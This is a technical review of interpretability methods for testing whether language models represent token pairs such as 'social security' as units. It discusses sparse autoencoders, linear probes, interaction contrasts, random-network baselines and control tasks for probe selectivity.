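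In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) offer an explanation for why dictionaries contain so many token pairs. A sparse autoencoder is trained to keep its average reconstruction error low. Some short sequences occur millions of times more often than others, so learning features for the common ones lowers this error, whether or not the model does anything special with them. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that in public autoencoders trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, 35–45% of the features reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common bigrams, with some features doing both. Single tokens dominate in early layers and bigrams in later ones, after attention has brought in more context.

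These autoencoders take the residual stream as input, so they come closer than neurons to testing the full residual stream. But a feature that helps reconstruct a bigram may not be specific to it. Dooms and Wilhelm labelled the first 21 features of the layer 8 autoencoder by hand. Thirteen responded to a single token or a set of single tokens. Three responded to collections of bigrams: the token after "sorry" or "apologize", numbers in brackets, and the "s" in expressions like "20s". None responded to just one pair.

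The bigrams that the autoencoders reconstruct best also don't seem to be the most useful ones to merge. The well-reconstructed pairs include "of the" and "in the", and their frequency in the training text is enough to explain the low error. Error tends to fall as a bigram becomes more frequent, though less steeply than for single tokens.

Dooms and Wilhelm then changed the autoencoder so that it no longer had to spend features on the current token. They added a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary:

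$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{lookup}}(t)$$

Here $f(x)$ holds the feature activations, and $W_{\mathrm{lookup}}(t)$ is the vector for the current token $t$. With the lookup table, the autoencoder needed about 25% fewer active features for the same reconstruction error, and fewer than 5% of the features were active for any single token fed in alone. Many of the remaining features still depended on short sequences, but often on a family of them. For example, one feature responded to "shown that", "found that" and "revealed that". Its score as a detector of "shown that" would depend on how many of the negatives missing the first token were "found that" or "revealed that".

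### Probes on the full residual stream

Kantamneni and colleagues have come closest to the test needed here. They compared probing methods on 113 tasks, which include all 21 compounds. Their standard method was logistic regression with an L2 penalty on the whole vector at the last token, which has 3,584 dimensions in their main model, Gemma 2 9B. They trained on up to 1,024 examples per task, scored each probe by its AUC on held-out text, and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

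The experiments tested whether dictionary features make better probes than ordinary activations, and mostly they don't. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, the dictionary probes did better on 2.2% of the tasks. At layer 20, which gave the best results overall, logistic regression on the full vector was the best method more often than any alternative, including small neural networks.

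The study leaves a lot open about token pairs. The main comparisons average over all 113 tasks, 92 of which have nothing to do with compounds. The researchers also chose layer 20 for its average over all the tasks, including ones such as recognising front-page headlines, so it may not be the best layer for bigrams. The AUC combines both types of hard negatives. There seems to be no published full-vector study of hundreds or thousands of pairs.

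Their most detailed result about a pair concerns a dictionary feature for "living room", which had an AUC of 0.99 on English text. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the AUC dropped to 0.64 and the feature was inactive on the French phrase. They count this as a failure to generalise. That is right if the goal is to detect the concept, but a bigram feature should be inactive here because the French text doesn't contain the tokens "living" and "room".

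The probes were tested on eight datasets with altered text, including translated versions of "living room", "social security" and "control group". Full-vector logistic regression often performed better on these datasets than the dictionary probes. The translated prompts don't contain the English token pair, so a full-vector probe that does well on them must have learned to use something about the meaning or the topic, even though every positive example in its training data contained the same two words.

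### Some tokens become harder to read with depth

A bigram probe may give different results at different layers because token identities aren't equally readable at every layer. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, using linear probes on the full hidden state of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Each probe uses the hidden state at one position to predict a single token from the whole vocabulary, rather than to detect a pair. The target is the current token, one of the three before it, or the next one. They trained a separate probe for each target at every layer, on 428,000 tokens of general text.

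On ordinary text, the probes' accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually through the layers, but at the last token of a name it dropped sharply within the early layers. The researchers tested names using 5,063 factual prompts that Llama 2 answered correctly, about subjects such as "Star Wars". Accuracy for both tokens dropped much more at "Wars" than at "Star". The researchers saw the same pattern at the end of words that the tokenizer splits, such as "inter" + "mitt" + "ent", using about 80,000 such words from Wikipedia, and again in Llama 3.

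Comparing subjects of different lengths suggests that merging causes the loss. The sharp drop occurred at two-token and three-token subjects, but at one-token subjects, where there is nothing to merge, the probes still identified the previous token almost every time. Feucht and colleagues interpret the drop as a trace of the model replacing the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

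The experiment shows that the usual direction for each token stops working at the end of a name, but "erasure" may be too strong a word for this. The probes had to pick one token out of 32,000 in Llama 2, using directions learned from about 13 examples per vocabulary item on average. If the model moves the information to a different direction at the end of a name, a probe trained on general text will miss it, but a probe trained on thousands of examples of that name could find it.

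The effect is also much clearer on average than in individual sequences. Feucht and colleagues built a score that is high when both a sequence's last token and the tokens before it become hard to read, and used it to extract likely units from 500 Wikipedia articles. In Llama 2, 44.9% of the roughly 1,800 extracted sequences were multi-token words or names, but the method found fewer than 2% of all such words in the articles. In Llama 3, only 5% of the extracted sequences were words or names. A sharp loss of token information is therefore weak evidence that the model treats any one pair as a unit.

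These results suggest that a bigram probe should succeed on almost any pair, including "of the", in the first layers after attention has copied the previous token. Both tokens should be easy to read there, and the probe can add up the two readings. In later layers, the probe should slowly get worse on ordinary pairs, at about the same rate as probes for the two individual tokens.

If the model merges a pair, the token probes should fail early, while the bigram probe should keep working because it can use whatever has replaced the two tokens. Names like "Star Wars" are the best candidates for merging. Compounds of whole words, such as "credit card", are less certain, because Feucht and colleagues didn't test them separately, and Busigin and Pinter found little merging in ordinary phrases like "the cat".

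These predictions also affect the choice of layer, because the layer with the highest AUC may well be an early one, where a bigram probe's success is the weakest evidence of merging. The 1,500-pair test covered only the first six of Gemma 3 4B's 34 layers, and the transcoder's single-feature AUC was highest in the first. Layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B is almost halfway through the model's 42 layers, so a high score there would be more informative if Gemma loses token information at a similar relative depth to Llama. A researcher could check this by training probes for the previous token, the current token and the pair at every layer, using the same excerpts, and looking for layers where only the pair probe still works.

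## Does the probe succeed only because both tokens can be read separately?

The probe may well succeed only because both tokens can be read separately. It can detect the pair by adding two single-token readings, so a high score on "social security" is not evidence of a pair direction. To test for one, researchers need cases where an additive code and a code with a pair direction would give different results.

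### Two readable tokens make every pair classifiable

In an additive code, each token has one vector for when it is the previous token and another for when it is the current one. With previous token $s$ and current token $t$, the activation is

$$x = u_s + v_t$$

Suppose $\langle p_a, x\rangle$ is 1 when the previous token is *a* and 0 otherwise, and $\langle c_b, x\rangle$ is 1 when the current token is *b* and 0 otherwise. If the probe for the pair is $w = p_a + c_b$, then $\langle w, x\rangle$ is 2 for the pair, 1 for every hard negative and 0 when neither token is present. A threshold of 1.5 classifies every case correctly, and the AUC is 1.

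The argument still holds if each single-token reading is less than 1/4 away from its correct value, because the pair then scores above 1.5 and all hard negatives score below it. But being able to *classify* each token isn't enough. Suppose both readings can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a token counts as present when its reading is above 0.5. The positives then fill one quarter of a square, and no straight line separates that quarter from the other three.

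The same construction works for every pair at once. GPT-2's vocabulary needs 100,514 single-token readouts, two for each token, and sums of two readouts cover all 2.5 billion pairs. These readouts don't need 100,514 dimensions either. If the token vectors have length 1, serve as their own probes and overlap by less than 0.2, every pair scores above 1.6 and every hard negative below 1.6. The earlier formula for random vectors, with a failure probability of 0.01, gives

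$$d = \frac{2}{0.2^2}\left(2\ln 100{,}514 + 4.61\right) \approx 1{,}380$$

A residual stream with about 1,400 dimensions could pass the probe test for all 2.5 billion token pairs even if it had no directions for individual pairs. The number of successful probes therefore doesn't measure how many pairs the model stores.

In real models, both tokens seem to be separately readable, at least in early layers, where Feucht and colleagues could identify the current and previous tokens with probes. For the current word, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that probes for the lexeme (the dictionary word behind forms such as "walk" and "walked") were more accurate on the residual stream than on attention outputs at nearly all depths. Nonlinear probes extracted more information about the lexeme, but some of the gain seemed to come from memorisation.

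The same objection applies to dictionary features. A transcoder unit applies its own threshold to a weighted sum of the MLP's input, so a unit that computes $\max(0,\ p + c - 1.5)$ is active only on the pair even if that input is purely additive. The 75.6% match rate that Shabalin and Piotrowski found for Gemma's transcoder features is therefore compatible with an additive residual stream. The MLP might still write something specific to the pair into its output, but it is risky to infer this from the transcoder alone, because they also found that transcoder features that don't copy a neuron are a poor guide to how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input.

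### Recovering the pair's value is harder

An additive code lets a linear probe classify the pair, but it limits how closely the probe can recover the pair's value of 1 or 0. Let $g(s,t)$ be the reading of any linear probe, including its constant. On an additive code, the reading is a term for the previous token plus a term for the current one. For any other tokens $a'$ and $b'$, it follows that

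$$g(a,b) - g(a,b') - g(a',b) + g(a',b') = 0$$

The correct values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the same combination of them equals 1. The four errors must make up this difference of 1, so at least one of them is 1/4 or larger in size. The probe $\tfrac12(p + c) - \tfrac14$ reaches this bound, where $p$ and $c$ are the two single-token readings. It gives 0.75 for the pair, 0.25 for each hard negative and −0.25 for neither token, so every error is exactly 1/4 in size.

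The definition of linear accessibility in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* has no constant term. If the reading is 0 whenever neither token is present, the pair's reading must equal the sum of the two hard negatives' readings, so the worst error is at least 1/3. The probe $\tfrac13(p + c)$ achieves this minimum. In a real residual stream, though, any component shared by all activations can serve as the constant, so 1/4 is the safer bound.

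If the code is additive, a probe can classify the pair perfectly even though the pair is not linearly accessible with an error below 1/4. A researcher could test for an additive code by fitting a linear regression to a target that is 1 for the pair and 0 for the other three combinations of tokens. If the four combinations are equally common and there is no noise, the best additive prediction explains exactly two thirds of the variance. An error below 1/4 on all four combinations would rule out an additive code, but a larger error could also come from noise.

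The test needs examples with neither token, because $p + c - 1$ is exactly 1 on the pair and 0 on both kinds of hard negative. The two published recipes for bigram datasets include only these three kinds of example, so even the pair's value can't distinguish the two codes in datasets built from them.

The activations of an additive code can be described with 2.5 billion pair features, one active at a time, or with 100,514 token features, two active at a time. Peng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, any dictionary smaller than the true one must use at least twice as many features on some text. The token description uses exactly twice as many, so the theorem is consistent with both descriptions. It would favor the token description only if active features varied in strength, but a token is either present or absent.

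The same theory also allows a model to have pair features alongside token features. It covers hierarchies in which a child feature is active only when its parent is. For example, "social security" would be a child of "the current token is *security*". The theory predicts that a large enough sparse autoencoder recovers both parent and child features. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, using hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, and recovery at every level was best when the autoencoder had 65,000 or 131,000 features. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether a language model has a separate feature for a given pair.

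### AND comes free, but XOR does not

A bigram feature is the AND of two token features. XOR, which is true when exactly one of them is present, is a useful contrast because an additive code doesn't make it readable by a linear probe. If the four combinations are plotted as the corners of a square, XOR groups opposite corners together, and a straight line can classify at most three of the four corners correctly.

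In a 2024 post, later discussed in *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025), Sam Marks reported that XOR could be read from a language model's activations anyway. Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of true and false statements about cities, such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States". Linear probes on the layer 14 residual stream of Llama 2 13B, at the final full stop, could detect whether a statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". They also detected the XOR of the two with near-perfect accuracy on held-out statements, although this combination has no obvious use.

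Marks then split the statements into those with "not" and those without, and subtracted each group's mean activation from the statements in that group. After this, no linear probe could do well on "contains *not*", but a linear probe could still read its XOR with "Alice". The result also held for XORs of unrelated words, such as "true" and "banana", at the end of random text.

An additive code can't explain this, and the replies offered several explanations. One is that some combinations are useful. For example, negation reverses whether a statement is true, so a model needs something like an XOR to handle "not". Early layers might also compute many combinations because the information that determines which ones later layers will need isn't available yet. Another explanation is interference. If two features rely on some of the same attention heads or neurons, the model writes one slightly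 differently when the other is present, and a probe can use even a small difference if it is consistent.

Marks favored a third explanation, in which the XOR comes from features that the model computes for other reasons. If a model has a feature for "Michael Jordan", a probe can calculate the XOR of "Michael" and "Jordan" by adding the two name features and subtracting twice the feature for the full name. For unrelated words such as "true" and "banana", the probe would have to combine weak evidence from many features, and Marks found it surprising that this could give near-perfect accuracy. Chance alone also seems insufficient, since in a copy of the model with shuffled weights, the XOR of "Alice" and "not" was no more readable than an additive code allows.

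The finding may not hold for all models and features. One commenter tried a similar test on another model, using "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews as the two features. Probes for each feature alone were over 90% accurate, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%, which is the highest accuracy a probe can get by adding the two features' separate contributions.

Even in Marks's data, the XOR was a small part of the activations. "Not" and "Alice" appeared along the first and third principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onward. This suggests that almost any two tokens could have a small joint effect. Finding one for "social security" would rule out an exactly additive code, but it wouldn't show that the model had learned a separate feature for this pair.

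### How a network can compute every pair without storing any

Newgas's toy model shows how this can happen. It has 100 yes-or-no inputs, three of which are active at a time, and one layer of 1,000 neurons. Newgas trained it so that a linear readout of the neurons gives the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs. The model had too few neurons to use a separate one for each pair, but even when Newgas gave it enough, every neuron contributed to every pair.

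Each neuron has one of two weights for each input, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, apparently assigned at random. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups: those with the higher weight on both (A), on only the first (B1), on only the second (B2) and on neither (C). The table shows each group's output with a bias of 0.05, ignoring other inputs.

| Neurons | Neither input active | Only the first | Only the second | Both |
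|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND. Other active inputs add noise, but the readout reduces it by averaging over the many neurons in each group. A probe could therefore recover a pair's value with an error well below 1/4, even though no part of the network is devoted to that pair. Newgas found a similar pattern of readouts when the first layer stayed frozen at random values.

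A linear readout of the same four groups can also give the XOR, but its weight vector is about 2.4 times as long as the one for a single input. Since training usually penalises large weights, a probe for a single feature will tend to avoid the XOR direction. Newgas suggests this is one reason such probes often still work on new kinds of text, even if XORs are readable.

Some of the toy models did not compute the AND when at least 10 of the 100 inputs were active, especially when they had no more neurons than inputs. Instead, their output for two inputs $v_1$ and $v_2$ was roughly $0.4(v_1 + v_2)$, which is a purely additive readout. Least squares gives the factor 0.4 if the output must be 0 when neither input is active and the cases with one and two active inputs are weighted equally. Training can therefore produce an additive solution even when the target is explicitly a function of pairs.

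### Tests that separate the two codes

Most of the tests need all four combinations of two previous and two current tokens, such as "social security", "social media", "national security" and "national media". Ideally, all four follow the same preceding texts, so that an effect of the topic isn't mistaken for an effect of the pair. If a researcher uses several replacement tokens, the examples with neither token of the pair must contain the same replacements in the same proportions as the hard negatives.

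| Test | Additive code | Code with a pair direction |
|---|---|---|
| Add two single-token probes | As good as a trained pair probe | Can be worse than a trained pair probe |
| Interaction contrast of the four means | Zero | The pair direction |
| XOR probe on four equal groups | AUC of 0.5 | AUC of up to 1 |
| Pair probe after removing single-token means | AUC of 0.5 on hard negatives | AUC of up to 1 on hard negatives |
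| Compare frequent and rare pairs | No difference if the tokens are equally readable | Larger interaction for frequent pairs |

The researcher trains one probe for "the previous token is *social*" on text where the current token is never "security", and another for "the current token is *security*" on text where the previous token is never "social", so neither is trained on the pair. The researcher then adds the two probes. If the sum detects the pair as well as a probe trained on it, the pair probe could succeed without the model having a separate direction for the pair. The model could still have such a direction, since the individual tokens may remain readable alongside it. The comparison is therefore most informative in layers where the individual tokens have become hard to read.

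**The interaction contrast.** Let $\mu_{11}$ be the mean activation for the pair, $\mu_{10}$ and $\mu_{01}$ the means with only the first or only the second token, and $\mu_{00}$ the mean with neither. The contrast is

$$\Delta = \mu_{11} - \mu_{10} - \mu_{01} + \mu_{00}$$

On an additive code, every token vector appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so $\Delta$ is zero. If the pair adds a vector of its own, $\Delta$ equals that vector. Here are two invented codes with two-dimensional activations:

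| Text | Additive code | Code with a pair direction |
|---|---|---|
| national media | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| social media | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| national security | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| social security | (3, 2) | (3.4, 2.8) |

Score each activation $(h_1, h_2)$ by $\tfrac12(h_1 - 1) + (h_2 - 1)$. In both codes, "national media" scores 0 and the hard negatives score 1. The pair scores 2 in the additive code and 3 in the other, so the same probe with a threshold of 1.5 is perfect on both. The contrast tells them apart:

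$$(3, 2) - (3, 1) - (1, 2) + (1, 1) = (0, 0)$$

$$(3.4, 2.8) - (3, 1) - (1, 2) + (1, 1) = (0.4, 0.8)$$

With real data, noise gives the estimated contrast a nonzero length even if the code is additive. In 2,560 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each and 800 independent examples per group, noise alone would produce a length of about 3.6. To correct for this, the researcher can compute the contrast separately on two halves of the data and take the dot product of the two results. If the code is additive, this dot product is zero on average.

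An XOR probe has an AUC of exactly 0.5 if its score is additive in the two tokens and the four groups are equally large. Adding "social" changes the score by the same amount whether the current token is "media" or "security", but it changes the label in opposite directions. For every positive-negative pair that the probe ranks correctly, it therefore ranks another incorrectly. This also holds with noise, if the noise has the same distribution in all four groups. AUC is a better measure than accuracy because accuracy can reach 75% even when the code is additive.

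In the invented example, the weights $(1, -4)$ give an XOR AUC of 0.5 on the additive code and 0.75 on the other code. No weights give an AUC of 1 because the pair's vector lies in the same plane as the token vectors. A vector outside that plane would make the XOR perfectly readable, so the contrast can detect some interactions that the XOR probe only partly picks up.

**Removing the single-token means.** The researcher subtracts from each activation the mean for its previous token and the mean for its current token, then adds back the overall mean. With four groups of equal size, this leaves only noise if the code is additive. In the other invented code, it leaves $(0.1, 0.2)$ for "social security" and "national media", and $(-0.1, -0.2)$ for the two hard negatives. A probe can then separate "social security" from the hard negatives, but not from "national media", which contains neither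 token.

In ordinary text, some tokens often occur together, so subtracting the two means separately can leave token information behind. Fitting all the previous-token and current-token vectors jointly by least squares avoids this. The fit should use only training data.

**Frequent and rare pairs.** Storing a pair that almost never appears in the training data would probably do little to improve a model's predictions. If probes work equally well on "social security" and on a nonsensical pair such as "social pencil", their success on the first is little evidence that the model stores it as a pair. The researcher should match the pairs by how readable their tokens are and then compare the interaction contrasts rather than the AUCs, which may be close to 1 for both. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only frequent pairs, so their data can't provide this comparison.

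### Probes built from shared parts

Recent work on tensor product representations goes a step beyond adding two probes, by calculating many probes from one set of shared parts. In such a representation, each item (a filler) has one vector, each position or grammatical function (a role) has another, and the model combines the two by multiplication. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, describe a sentence such as "the actor will see the chef" by three combinations: "actor" as subject, "see" as verb and "chef" as object. With filler vectors $f_i$ and role vectors $r_i$, the activation is approximately

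$$h = W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i r_i^{\top}\Big) + b$$

where "vec" turns the matrix of products into one long vector. Zhang and McCoy fitted this equation to the activations and then derived linear probes from it. To read the subject, they undo $W$ as far as possible, multiply by a vector that cancels every role except the subject, and compare the result with each filler vector. All three steps are linear, so together they make up a single linear probe.

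These calculated probes largely matched the accuracy of trained ones in tests on three language models, three text-embedding models and small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. The calculated probes used the same filler vectors for subjects and objects, which suggests that the separate trained probes rely partly on shared structure.

For a bigram, the fillers would be the two tokens and the roles would be "previous" and "current". The sum then has one term for each token, so it is an additive code. It has the extra restriction that a token's vectors as "previous" and as "current" come from the same filler. Zhang and McCoy didn't test bigrams, but one of their experiments is close to the interaction contrast. In the recurrent networks, they took the activation for the sequence 2 1 7, subtracted the one for 3 1 0 and added the one for 3 5 0. Under an additive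 code, the result should be the activation for 2 5 7. The correct sequence was the nearest match 99.2% of the time.

However, a nearest match can still be correct when there is a small interaction, and the fit was looser in large models. In the embedding model ModernBERT, making the same change of subject in different sentences moved the activation in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.89 rather than 1. In the language models, the equation explained over 60% of the variance at the full stop, so interactions may still account for a considerable share.

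*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes can decode the colour on each square from the model's activations. Lee and colleagues trained a probe with one vector per square, one vector per colour and a matrix that combines them. They could recover the linear probes directly from this probe's parameters, so here too a large set of working probes came from a smaller set of parts.

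### Interactions without a purposeful pair feature

Even if a test finds an interaction, the model may have no feature for the pair, because ordinary parts of a transformer create interactions as side effects.

One is normalisation, which rescales the residual stream vector to a roughly fixed length before an attention block or MLP reads it. Suppose all activations share a vector of length 1, "social" adds a second vector of length 1 and "security" a third, all at right angles. The activation has length 1 with neither token, $\sqrt2$ with one and $\sqrt3$ with both. Dividing each activation by its length therefore shrinks the token vectors more when both tokens are present. The contrast changes from zero to $(-0.13, -0.13, 0.16)$ along the "social", "security" and shared directions. The four activations no longer lie in one plane, so a linear probe could classify even the XOR perfectly. Probing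 the stream before normalisation removes only part of the effect, because earlier layers have already read normalised vectors and added their outputs to the stream.

Attention can also make the contrast nonzero. Kamoda and colleagues found that how strongly a head copies the previous token can depend on the current one. Suppose a head gives "social" a weight of 0.8 when the current token is "security" but 0.5 when it is "media", and gives "national" a weight of 0.5 in both cases. Ignoring what the head copies from other positions, the contrast is 0.3 times the vector that it copies from "social". This strengthens the signal that the previous token is "social" without adding a new direction for the pair. A researcher can check for this by removing the part of the contrast that lies along the single-token vectors.

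MLPs can also produce interactions in new directions, as Newgas's toy model does for all its pairs, so the additive prediction of exactly zero is too easy to reject in a real model. A better baseline is the range of interactions among rare pairs whose tokens are equally readable. If the interaction for "social security" is much larger than nearly all of those, training has probably led the model to represent that pair in a way it doesn't represent arbitrary pairs.

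## Could an untrained network or the probe itself produce the same result?

Either could produce the same result. A layer with random weights combines its inputs in so many ways that a linear probe can often read token pairs from it, including the interaction between the tokens that an additive code lacks. A flexible probe can also learn arbitrary associations between words and labels. A researcher therefore needs to know how well the same probe does in cases where training can't have produced a feature for the pair.

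### How random neurons compute every pair

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove that one layer of randomly connected neurons can make the AND of every pair of inputs linearly readable, with far fewer neurons than pairs. In their first construction, each input feature connects to each neuron with a small probability $q$. Every connection has a weight of 1 and every neuron has a bias of −1, so a neuron's output is

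$$h = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{j\ \text{connected}} z_j - 1\Big)$$

and stays at zero unless at least two of its inputs are active. To read one pair, average the neurons that happen to be connected to both of its inputs.

With 10,000 neurons, $q = 1/20$, and GPT-2's 100,514 token features as inputs, about $10{,}000 \times (1/20)^2 = 25$ neurons are connected to both "the previous token is *social*" and "the current token is *security*". On "social security", each of these neurons gives $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, so their average is 1. On "national security", one of these neurons gives 1 only if it is also connected to "the previous token is *national*", which is true of one neuron in 20.

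| Text | Average reading |
|---|---|
| social security | 1 |
| national security | 0.05 |
| social media | 0.05 |
| national media | 0.0025 |

The interaction contrast of these readings is about 0.90, whereas an additive code would give zero. An untrained layer can therefore pass the interaction tests, although nothing in it is specific to "social security". Some replacements for "social" give higher readings than "national", but even the highest of the roughly 50,000 would typically be only about 0.32, with about 8 of the 25 neurons shared.

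The construction needs sparse inputs because each additional active feature, such as the topic, adds about 0.05 to the reading. A wider layer reduces this interference by allowing a smaller $q$. Hänni and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of active features, the width needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$ times a power of $\log m$, where $m$ is the number of inputs. Their proof uses the eighth power, which is about 300 million for 100,514 inputs, so the theorem gives no guarantee for layers of realistic width, even though the example works with 10,000 neurons.

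Their second construction is closer to how real networks start out. It draws the input weights from a normal distribution centred on zero and has no bias. To detect a pair such as "social security", the readout adds the neurons whose weights for the two tokens have the same sign and subtracts those whose weights have opposite signs. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and only two tokens are active, the same-sign neurons average 0.80 on "social security" and the opposite-sign neurons average 0.33. On "national security", both groups average 0.56, so the difference is zero apart from noise. With 10,000 neurons, and the readout scaled to give 1 for the pair, the noise is typically about 0.035.

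Shi and colleagues conclude that a successful probe for an AND may be detecting a function that is already linearly accessible in random activations. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could also explain Sam Marks's XOR results, although Marks found no such XOR after shuffling the model's weights.

One possible reason is that the theorem assumes the layer receives each input at full strength. But an untrained transformer's attention heads have random weights and don't single out the previous position, so in a 24-token excerpt the previous token makes up only about one twenty-fourth of what a head copies. The copied signal also contains little information about *where* "social" occurred. A probe on an untrained transformer might mostly detect that "social" is somewhere in the excerpt, which would still separate "social security" from most examples of "national security". Adding negatives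 in which "social" occurs a few tokens earlier would show whether this is happening.

### What each control rules out

Several baselines keep some parts of the original experiment and remove others.

| Control | What remains | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the current token | The current token only | The labels leak through the current token |
| All weights random | The architecture and the tokens | The pair is readable without any training |
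| Random layers, trained embeddings | Trained vectors for single tokens | The trained layers aren't needed |
| Arbitrary labels or pairs | The trained model and the probe | The probe can learn associations that the model had no reason to store |

The embedding layer is the easiest control to interpret. It has no information about the previous token, so the AUC should be no higher than the single-token baseline of 0.75. A clearly higher score suggests a mistake in the dataset, such as different capitalisation in positives and negatives. But this control can't detect clues in the surrounding text, because attention hasn't yet added any context.

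A fully random model can be a strong baseline because its embeddings point in unrelated directions, which makes individual tokens easy to tell apart. Training gives related words similar vectors, so an untrained model could even beat a trained one on a task that depends only on which tokens are present.

*Random layers with trained embeddings* separate the contribution of the embeddings from that of the layers above them. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses a version of this baseline to study how well models identify who did what to whom. The researchers train the token embeddings and output layer on the task but leave the transformer blocks random, then use a normalised score to correct for the baseline's result. For a bigram probe, copying the embeddings from the trained model and freezing them would be better, because training could otherwise enlarge the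 vectors for "social" and "security" until they were easy to detect after any random layer.

### Testing against many random copies

A single random model could do unusually well or badly by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes training the same probe on many random copies and counting how often they match the trained model. (The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.) With $B$ random copies, the estimated p-value is

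$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high as the trained model}}{B + 1}$$

The researchers tried this with 100 copies of BERT, an older Google language model, that had random weights. Probes for whether a film review is positive or negative did far better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did better on the trained model than on the random copies only in the middle layers. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack part-of-speech information, since much of it is already linearly available in the token embeddings.

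For bigrams, too, the test can't reveal any difference if the trained model and its random copies all have AUCs near 1. Testing many pairs also requires a stricter p-value threshold. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, but a standard correction for 1,500 tests requires about 0.00003, which would take some 30,000 copies. For a claim about pairs in general, averaging the difference in AUC between the trained and random models across pairs is more practical.

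### Control tasks and selectivity

Probing a random network shows what a probe can read from an untrained model. To measure how much the probe itself can learn, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, keep the trained model and replace the labels. Their control task for part-of-speech tagging gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, so if "dog" gets the tag for adjectives, every "dog" in the training and test data has that tag. These labels are therefore predictable from the word. If labels were drawn separately for each example, a probe could fit them in training but not predict them on new text.

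A probe can therefore succeed on the control task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity measures how much better it does on the real task:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a 2018 recurrent language model. On its first layer, a linear probe and a small neural network were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network was far better at memorising random ones.

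| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear probe memorised a lot too, so using a linear probe doesn't remove the problem. The researchers also ran ELMo's trained word embeddings through an untrained recurrent network. A linear probe was right 96.3% of the time on the output, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo's training had added almost nothing to that layer, but the probe's selectivity was only 20.6 on the untrained network, compared with 31.4 on the second layer.

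*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove the ambiguity of real language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible model just memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures only the probe, since the probe should then do equally well on any representation, including a random model's. Control accuracy also depends on how easily the probe can identify each word from the representation, as the ELMo results show. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This measure reflects both the effort of learning the task and the final result, and it doesn't require tuning the probe for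 selectivity.

A more basic difficulty with bigrams is that the label for "social security" is a fixed function of the tokens, just like a control label. The closest equivalent of a control task is a probe for an arbitrary pair such as "social pencil". If both probes have AUCs near 1, selectivity is near zero, even if the model has a separate direction for "social security".

A harder control would pair each of 20 previous tokens with each of 20 current tokens and label a random half of the 400 pairs positive. If the activations encode the two tokens only additively, a linear probe has just 39 adjustable numbers, including the constant, to fit these labels, so it will almost certainly fail. If the probe classifies the pairs correctly in new contexts, the activations must contain information about the tokens' interactions. Repeating the test on randomly initialized copies of the model would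 show whether that information depends on training.

### Comparing linear and nonlinear probes

*Model Internal Sleuthing* used control tasks with 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. At each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe and a neural network with 64 hidden units to identify a word's lexeme or its inflection, such as plural or past tense. For the control task, they gave each distinct word form a random label.

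Selectivity was about 0.4–0.6 for inflection but close to zero for lexemes, although linear probes on English had somewhat higher lexeme selectivity. Halfway through Gemma 2 2B, the linear probe had an accuracy of 0.963 on inflection and got about 40% of the control labels right, for a selectivity of 0.565. On lexemes, its accuracy was 0.694 and its selectivity was 0.136.

We would expect low selectivity for lexemes even if the model represents them clearly, because a lexeme depends almost entirely on the word form, and so does a random label for that form. Low selectivity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the probes mostly use surface correlations, which is how the researchers interpret it. Inflection is different because thousands of words share a category such as "plural", so a probe can learn one rule instead of memorising each word. A single bigram resembles a lexeme in this respect,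 so its selectivity will probably be low too.

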